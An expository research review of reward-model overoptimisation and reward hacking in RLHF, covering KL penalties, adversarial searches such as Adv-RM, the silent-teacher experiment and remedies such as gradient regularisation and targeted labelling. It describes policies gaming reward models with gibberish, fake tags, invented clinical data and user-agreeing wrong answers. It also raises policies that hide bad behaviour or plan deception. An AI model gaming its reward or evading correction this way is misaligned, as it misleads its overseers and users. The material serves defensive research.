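Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without sampling new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied DPO and two related methods to models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. As they allowed more divergence, summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With the loosest limits on divergence, the policies performed best after training on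 a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these results too, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one method, IPO. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy may learn the preferences better. This could explain why size helped here but not in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who enlarged the policy and left the reward model unchanged.

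### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward measured at a given KL divergence. If one run without a penalty passes through 20 nats and another settles there because of its penalty, the two policies have about the same gold reward at that divergence. The penalty therefore acts like early stopping. It can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward, but it does not raise the peak.

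At the same divergence, the penalised policy had a higher proxy reward. This is expected, since the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy that moves no further from the reference. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL limit restricts the policy, but training still maximises the same faulty score.

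Lambert disagrees that the penalty is equivalent to stopping early, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, although training may take more steps to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that already discourages large changes from one update to the next.

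A penalty can also help by keeping training stable. In the reinforcement learning runs of *SuperHF* (2023), the average test reward was −2.86 without a penalty, −1.85 with a coefficient of 0.2, and −2.13 with 0.4. The paper attributes the poor results at low coefficients to unstable training. It also reports a fluent exploit from its own method, which replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. When asked how an ice cream machine works, a model trained this way without a penalty replied that the conversation violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every hostile prompt and some harmless ones.

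### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects the gold reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If the proxy is trained on $M$ comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$.

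Their theory assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Under the KL budget, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the others. Even a policy that always picked the best of the relevant responses could gain only about the difference between the highest of $2pM$ normal draws and the average.

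More data therefore raises the useful budget very slowly. With $p = 1$, 600 comparisons support at most 7.1 nats and 300,000 support at most 13.3. This 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%. Similarly, in the spheres experiments of Gilmer and colleagues, errors that were far rarer were only slightly further away.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, while curves based on $\ln M$, $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%. The data clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. $\sqrt{\ln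 M}$ fit better than $\ln M$ for the two larger proxies, but $\ln M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy.

The assumption of normally distributed rewards was only approximately true. For all four prompts the team examined, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side. The formula also describes a ceiling on the gain, so it explains why the gold reward stops rising but not why it falls.

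The experiment is especially relevant to fluent outputs because Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They only selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had written, so gibberish cannot explain the limit. Even among ordinary responses, a proxy can guide only a limited amount of optimisation.

### A search that rewards disagreement

Ordinary training reinforces whatever raises the score, including real improvements, and may never reach errors that a dedicated search would find. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) built such a search, Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. The idea is that the two models may not overrate the same bad responses.

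Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack, $r_2$ the score from the other model, and $T(x)$ the average that $r_1$ gives to the starting model's responses to prompt $x$. The policy's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ makes the lower line always worse than the upper one. The policy must therefore score above average with the target before it can benefit from a low score with the other model. Bukharin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from values between 8 and 12, so a low $r_2$ matters much more than a very high $r_1$.

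In a synthetic test, the two 8-billion-parameter reward models learned from the same gold-labelled comparisons in different orders. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the target reward model scores the response above the starting model's average, but its gold score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting model's average gold score. If the gold scores are roughly normal, only about 2.5% of the starting model's responses score this low.

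For comparison, the team trained another policy on the target's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. On sets of 128 prompts, this policy met the strict criterion 2.85% of the time in training and 1.34% in testing, compared with 92.91% and 100% for Adv-RM. Severe errors were therefore uncommon even when ordinary training continued well past its best point. The overoptimised policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

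The comparison slightly favours Adv-RM because it generated four responses per prompt and submitted the one with the greatest disagreement. Adv-RM succeeded 73.27% of the time without its filtering step, but only 16.41% of the time when the two reward models had equal weight, and never without the threshold. Its high success rate therefore depended on both a strong reward for bad responses and the requirement that the target model still score them highly.

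Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models, using a looser criterion for success. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above another answer to the same prompt but a judge preferred the other answer. The table gives the success rates of ordinary overoptimisation and Adv-RM, as judged by people and by two language models. People judged about 50 examples per method without knowing which method had produced them.

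| Reward model attacked | People: ordinary | People: Adv-RM | DeepSeek-R1: ordinary | DeepSeek-R1: Adv-RM | Llama 405B: ordinary | Llama 405B: Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% | 32% | 99% | 14% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | 7% | 71% | 3% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% | 23% | 76% | 19% | 82% |

Ordinary overoptimisation does better by this criterion than by the strict one, partly because it can succeed by chance when two responses are almost equally good. Llama 405B's low figure for the 70-billion-parameter reward model may mean that the responses that fooled the reward model also fooled Llama 405B. That reward model was also the gold standard in the synthetic test, so the gold standard had exploitable errors too.

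Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron overrated long responses with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B overrated text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another.

Disagreement between reward models is a much better warning sign for Adv-RM's responses than for ordinary ones. In the synthetic test, its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 on Adv-RM's responses and −0.05 on the starting model's samples. The stronger correlation is partly due to the attack, which searches for responses that get a low score from a second model trained on gold labels. The weaker correlation is more important for a policy that stays fluent. Models trained on the same labels can share a mistake, such as overrating length, that comparing their scores will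 not reveal.

### How fluent are these responses?

Adv-RM's responses range from unusual but readable text to partial gibberish. Bukharin and colleagues report neither perplexity nor KL divergence, so we have to infer from the examples how far the responses are from ordinary writing.

A response that repeats the prompt is readable and perhaps not very improbable. Language models predict copied text easily, so once the copying has started, each further token probably adds little to the KL divergence. The response is still clearly bad, so it is a good candidate for an on-manifold error if the reference policy also repeats prompts sometimes.

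A response without punctuation is also readable, but it can require much more divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives punctuation 99% of the probability at the end of a sentence. Each omission then adds about 4.6 nats, or 92 nats over 20 sentences. The real total would be smaller, because after a few unpunctuated sentences the reference policy would assign a higher probability to further omissions. A typical KL penalty might still prevent such a response.

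Nonsense in the middle of a long answer is off-manifold, even if the text around it is fluent. Adv-RM started from an ordinary chat model and did not scramble the model's responses, so it is evidence that policy gradients can lead from fluent text to passages of gibberish that a leading reward model overrates. The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues could not show this because the reward model never received fluent text from their policy. But unlike ordinary reward maximisation, Adv-RM also rewarded its policy for scoring low on a second reward model, which steered it away from good answers.

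### Training on the errors that a search finds

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary response ranked above an adversarial one they had found, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

Policies could then train for about three times as long before reward hacking appeared. This suggests that ordinary training eventually exploits some of the same weaknesses as the search, or related ones. But in the synthetic test, the best policy was only slightly better than before. The repair mostly delayed the decline and did little to fix the errors that limit quality before the decline starts. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

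A failed attack does not prove that no errors remain. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that training against one kind of attack often protects poorly against others. They also note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired models on standard attacks.

Whether an attack finds exploitable errors also depends on how hard it searches. Tamber and colleagues edited a rejected response step by step until it outscored the preferred one, testing 256 versions at each of up to 512 steps. With smaller searches, reward models could look more robust than they were. Bukharin and colleagues had tried a weaker attack of this type, which swaps words for synonyms and tests at most 100 versions of each response. It never met their strict criterion, but this is better evidence that the search was limited than that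 there are no errors near fluent answers.

### Searching under a fluency limit

The clearest test of whether fluency makes errors harder to find is to run the same search under tighter and looser fluency limits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did this on a small scale. They first trained a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tended to write bad responses. At each position, the search considered the policy's $k$ most probable next tokens and chose the one with the best combination of reward and probability. The target was a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

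With $k = 5$, the search found bad responses that the reward model scored above good ones. With $k$ at 10 or more, it found them for more prompts, but the responses were less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept $k$ at 5. This comparison supports the view that exploitable errors are harder to find in fluent text, although the paper gives no numbers for it.

Under this limit, five choices at each of 100 positions still allow about $10^{70}$ responses, so a search can succeed even if only a tiny fraction are exploitable. Simpler methods, such as random edits, also found bad responses that this reward model overrated.

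"Readable" was a loose standard here, too. The readability score reaches zero only at a perplexity of 400 under GPT-2, or about 6 nats per token. One response full of misspellings scored 6.03, while the response preferred in the original data scored 3.38. A person could follow the misspelled response, but a normal chat model would rarely write it.

Fluent text is therefore safer in only some of these senses. Harmful errors appear to be infrequent in ordinary samples when the answers can be checked, and ordinary training usually produces real improvements first and seldom reaches severe errors soon after quality peaks. Neither finding rules out mild, widespread errors, such as a preference for padding, which can lower quality without making any one response terrible. Fluent text also contains exploitable errors that a directed search can find. Tighter fluency limits seem to make that search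 harder, but no one has measured by how much at a known KL divergence.

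## Is distance from the reference policy a good measure of how exploitable an output is?

A KL penalty lowers a policy's reward for outputs that the reference policy would seldom write, on the assumption that the reward model is less reliable there. This assumption can fail. Researchers have found bad behaviour close to the reference policy, where the penalty hardly discourages it, and good behaviour far away, which the penalty needlessly excludes.

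### Simple acts that people would never do

Developers trust a reference policy largely because it imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that staying close to an imitator is much less safe than staying close to the people it imitates. Limited data leaves an imitator uncertain about what people would do in a new situation, so it has to assign some probability to acts they would never choose, and an optimiser can find those acts and make them common.

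Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training a reference policy to imitate people whose behaviour is $\tau$ makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, but neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Suppose that shop assistants never insult a customer, and that their imitator differs only in doing so once in 1,000 conversations. $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is then only 0.001 nats. If a policy raises the rate to one in 100 and changes nothing else, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.014 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite because the assistants never insult anyone.

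Their Theorem 1 concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program can express, and gives a program of $b$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-b}$. Now suppose that something happens for the first time. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that agrees with it up to this event and afterwards pursues high reward. The second program is longer only because it must also describe the event, the reward, a search for a good strategy and the value to aim for. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, and no earlier data can separate them because they made the same predictions. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking strategy at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability, so a policy that always follows this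 strategy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \Delta \ln 2 .$$

For example, adding 100 bits would require at most 69 nats over the policy's remaining lifetime, no matter how long that is or how decent the people were.

More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred in it takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

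They still prefer KL divergence to the alternative they examined, total variation distance, which uses differences between probabilities instead of ratios. With a cap on that distance, only acts that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the people. A limit on KL divergence at least keeps an act impossible if the reference policy gives it no probability.

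### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student, and a policy initialized from Mixtral wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was, as scored by DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

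An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the policy found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never learned anything. The team instead designed the policy so that its divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The policy learned to say nothing, although a teacher could earn this reward by being encouraging. The student, played by Mixtral, then tended to say nothing too, and DistilBERT scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it could not force the silence, but it used almost the whole budget to move towards it.

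GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. It chose plain Mixtral's transcript over the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of pairs and over the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. It chose the 10-nat policy's transcript over the 20-nat policy's in 82.3%.

Silence requires little divergence because Mixtral's predictions depend on the preceding text. Mixtral assigns a low probability to the teacher's first empty line, but after a few of them it assigns a high probability to another, so most of the KL divergence comes from the first few replies. The repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2 sustain themselves in the same way. Random gibberish does not, because each new token is as improbable as the last.

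This is why the total divergence matters and the average per token can mislead. A total of 20 nats averages less than 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens and less than 0.04 over twice as many, so the longer conversation would seem to have stayed closer to normal. But when Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without allowing more total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The policy uses the divergence once, to switch to a new pattern, and a longer conversation gives it more time to continue that pattern.

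A policy within ten nats of Mixtral can almost always produce a pattern that Mixtral produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep ignoring a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations, and infer that the silent-teacher policy is further from people than from Mixtral. This is a guess, as they did not count such conversations. Web text also contains blank forms and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may produce the pattern because it saw similar text in training, and not because of uncertainty about what teachers do.

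The experiment leaves other parts of the theory untested. Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and Mixtral only loosely resembles it. The theorem also relies on reward-seeking strategies being simple because they seek reward, whereas empty replies are simple for other reasons. The reward was also crude. DistilBERT was not really wrong to label an empty reply "neutral", but a reward model trained on comparisons of teachers' answers would probably score one very low. The experiment still shows that a simple, self-sustaining habit can dominate a policy's behaviour within a KL budget that looks strict.

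Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each act the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. If one of the hypotheses is true, the imitator never gives an act more probability than people do, so limiting divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. No one yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

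### What a limit on distance can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the best theoretical case for penalising distance. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy's. The paper proves that a penalty on distance can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

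The reason fits in a few lines. Rescale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $G$ so that each has average 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call their correlation $\rho$. Then $P = \rho\, G + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ also has average 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $G$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of $\varepsilon$ by more than the square root of its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. It follows that

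$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

So distance limits the damage that the error can do, but this is a worst-case limit, and ordinary optimisation can be far from the worst case. One example is best-of-$n$ sampling with a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, where the chi-squared divergence is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$. At $n = 4$ the proxy rises by 1.03 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.44. At $n = 100$ the proxy rises by 2.51, and the formula allows the true reward to fall. But if the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, the true reward rises by 2.0 standard deviations. The same distance can therefore accompany a large fall or a large rise in the true reward, depending on where the errors are.

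For policies that act in several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing occupancy measures instead of actions. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. Suppose a driving policy must choose at the first of 1,000 steps whether to leave the road, and then drives exactly as the reference policy would. If it leaves the road half the time and the reference policy does so 1% of the time, the divergence between their actions averages only 0.0016 nats per step because, as with the silent teacher, the one step where they differ is averaged with 999 where they don't. The divergence between their occupancy measures is about 1.6 nats, because the policy spends half its time off the road and the reference policy spends only 1% of its time there.

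In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalties on occupancy measures gave better true reward than penalties on actions. In some settings, it was hard to tune an action penalty to prevent reward hacking while still allowing improvement. But for a single reply to a fixed prompt, the two approaches are the same if the whole reply counts as one action, because the policy has no influence over the prompt. In that case, the main change is the use of the harsher chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The difference between the two kinds of penalty matters more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

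### Good behaviour at a large distance

A distance penalty can only be as good as its reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that when the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty caps performance, while a weak one lets the policy exploit the reward again. If the reward model could be made reliable further from the reference policy, the cap would be unnecessary.

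Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to do this without collecting new preferences. They start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it against the responses that it would itself select. At each step, the base model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the current reward model picks its favourite. Training then lowers the favourite's score relative to a typical response, but it must still predict the original human comparisons. With $L(r)$ for the prediction loss on those comparisons and $\lambda$ for its weight, the objective is

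$$\min_r\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{best-of-}n(r)}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)]\Big) + \lambda\, L(r).$$

The reward model keeps high scores that the human data support, because removing them would raise the loss, but it tends to lose high scores for responses the data don't cover. This makes it pessimistic: it gives unfamiliar responses low scores unless there is evidence in their favour.

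The team then trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the summaries against human-written ones. The starting policy's summaries won 25.6% of the comparisons.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | With KL penalty: divergence (nats) | No penalty: win rate | No penalty: divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
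| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, training against the ordinary reward model led to the familiar collapse. Training against the pessimistic one led to a policy that produced good summaries despite being 114 nats from the reference. Under the usual reasoning about KL divergence, a policy that far away should be well into the region where the reward model fails.

But moving that far from the reference policy barely improved the win rate, which was 40.8%, against 40.2% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model at 9.2 nats. The experiment is stronger evidence that a distant policy can be good than that staying close makes a policy much worse. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The unpenalised policy scored 98.3 on the sentiment measure that had also supplied the training preferences, while ordinary training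 with a penalty scored 91.8.

It is also unclear why the method kept the reward model reliable at 114 nats. The fine-tuning used best-of-64 responses, which by the usual formula are only about 3.2 nats from the model that wrote them, and the team's theorem covers only best-of-$n$ policies that the preference data represent well. The models were small, and a single language model judged all the summaries, so it's too early to expect the same from larger systems.

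### Flat regions of the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use sharpness instead of distance as the warning sign. They argue that a reward model's errors are often sharp, meaning that a small change to the response makes the score drop. True quality should change only gradually between responses that mean nearly the same thing. If two such responses differ in true quality by at most 0.5 points but the reward model scores them 3 points apart, it predicts that people would choose the higher-scored one 95% of the time, when the correct figure is at most 62%. A policy on a sharp peak is therefore probably exploiting an error, regardless of its distance from the reference policy.

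To avoid sharp peaks in the reward, the method subtracts a penalty for the squared length of the policy gradient. This favours solutions where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly alter the reward. The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to adjust the update. It has no term for the distance from the reference policy.

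They compared it with a KL penalty on two kinds of task, using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The first was general instruction following, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared outputs with reference answers to give win rates. The second was school mathematics (GSM8K), where a small language model judged the answers during training and the table shows true accuracy.

| Training method | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
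|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the mathematics policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's answers ended up almost always wrong. The gradient norm increased just as the exploitation began. Both kinds of penalty helped, but gradient regularisation helped more in every column of the results.

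In an experiment that bears more directly on distance, they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts with a KL penalty, but regularly replaced the reference policy with the current one, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Each replacement multiplies the ideal policy by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $i$ rounds the optimum is the same as for a single fixed reference with the weaker penalty $\beta/i$. For Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty they tried worked as well as replacing the reference, though a weaker one would have if only the final trade-off between reward and distance mattered. According to a gold reward model, the policy with replacements won 78.1% of comparisons and the one with a fixed reference won 62.2%. Replacement also did better for two of the other three models, and made no real difference for the third.

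Ackermann and colleagues think this is because each round continued after the reward had levelled off. In that phase the gradient shrank, and the reward model's predictions about the policy's responses became more accurate. Both the path the optimiser took and the distance it covered affected how many errors it exploited.

Their theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also does not cover peaks that are flat but wrong, though the team had not encountered any in their experiments. The best-known fluent errors may be of this kind. If a reward model overrates length, deleting one sentence from a padded answer lowers the score only slightly, and the same is probably true of removing one compliment from a flattering answer. Gradient regularisation could then protect against odd formatting tricks but leave a preference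 for padding in place, though the experiments do not test this.

### Which outputs should people label?

New human labels can repair a reward model without anyone having to guess where it fails, provided that the labelled outputs include the failures. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs people should label. If the reward model overrates an output that the reference policy seldom writes, labels on the reference policy's ordinary samples will almost never reveal the mistake, and optimisation will then make that output common.

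Envelope sampling takes samples from a model already optimised against the faulty judge and gives extra weight to those that the model writes less often. In one test, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete they were. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, including invented ones. Only 1.6% of the starting model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes, had a language model use the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions, and trained the note-writing model against the revised judge. After this training, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight labelled notes were ordinary samples, compared with 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

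A second test used trivia questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model chose between that answer and the right one, and the judge favoured agreement with the user. Optimisation raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, but with 256 labels on envelope samples it was 2.1%. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

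These errors are very close to the reference policy. On a single question, raising the chance of a wrong answer from 3.1% to 37.7% takes only 0.67 nats of KL divergence, so a budget strict enough to prevent it would prevent almost any learning. Distance also determines how many ordinary responses people would have to read before finding the error.

The clinical results depend on a language model used in place of physicians, and the trivia test allowed only two answers per question. The theory also assumes that the judge is roughly right at the start, which developers usually can't check.

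### Do reward models need to withstand attack?

If distance is only a rough guide to a reward model's errors, one response is to demand reward models with no exploitable errors. Researchers have disputed for several years whether this is necessary. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR AI, argues that most plans for aligning an advanced system use a "helper" model, such as a reward model, to train or check it. If the helper provides the training signal, training rewards the system for exploiting the helper.

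Gleave expects helpers to remain exploitable. A decade of research had not produced an image classifier that could resist a determined attacker, and the Go program KataGo was vulnerable despite its strength. FAR AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The essay gives a 20% chance that someone will solve the problem before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that no one ever will, but these are personal estimates. The Go opponent also searched for weaknesses deliberately, as Adv-RM does, whereas ordinary policy training only follows the reward.

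Critics reply that a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, for as long as developers use it. When the policy finds an exploit, the bad outputs appear among the samples that people compare, people's labels lower the scores of those outputs, and training continues. On this view, poor robustness means only that developers must collect human feedback more often. The failures should also be harmless, since a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model mostly produces useless text.

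The clinical experiment supports this reply. Dandapanthula and colleagues also labelled eight notes from the optimised model without any reweighting, which is close to what developers do when they collect fresh feedback. After training against the revised judge, severe fabrications appeared in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 29 when the labels came from the starting model and 4 with envelope sampling. Retraining on Adv-RM's attacks likewise delayed reward hacking.

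There is disagreement about how much feedback this takes. The number of rounds should stay manageable if every label fixes a whole family of exploits, but it could grow exponentially if people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, in which case the reward model would save little work over asking people directly. Gleave also warns that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can respond. The essay suggests returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and retraining it with the improved reward model. The policy would then keep nothing it had learned from the old errors, and the reward model would only have to resist exploits that had already been corrected. This would require more training and more labels, but it would also address the worry that a policy rewarded for bad behaviour might learn to hide it when corrected instead of stopping.

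The reply also depends on people recognising the exploit. They can spot gibberish and invented vital signs, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment often missed persuasive wrong answers. The users' ratings in the GPT-4o update were also fresh feedback. Fresh feedback therefore works best against errors that the labellers do not share.

Some people think the KL penalty is enough to stop a policy from exploiting its reward. Others argue that the penalty keeps the policy from writing gibberish but doesn't control what it plans, so the policy could still reason in fluent paragraphs towards an exploit.

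The objection is literally false, because the divergence of a whole response covers everything in it, including any plan. But the silent teacher shows why it is nearly true in practice. Given the first steps of a plan, the reference policy tends to predict the rest, so most of the penalty comes at the point where the policy commits to the plan. A plan to deceive the reader is then penalized no more than an equally rare plan to answer in verse.
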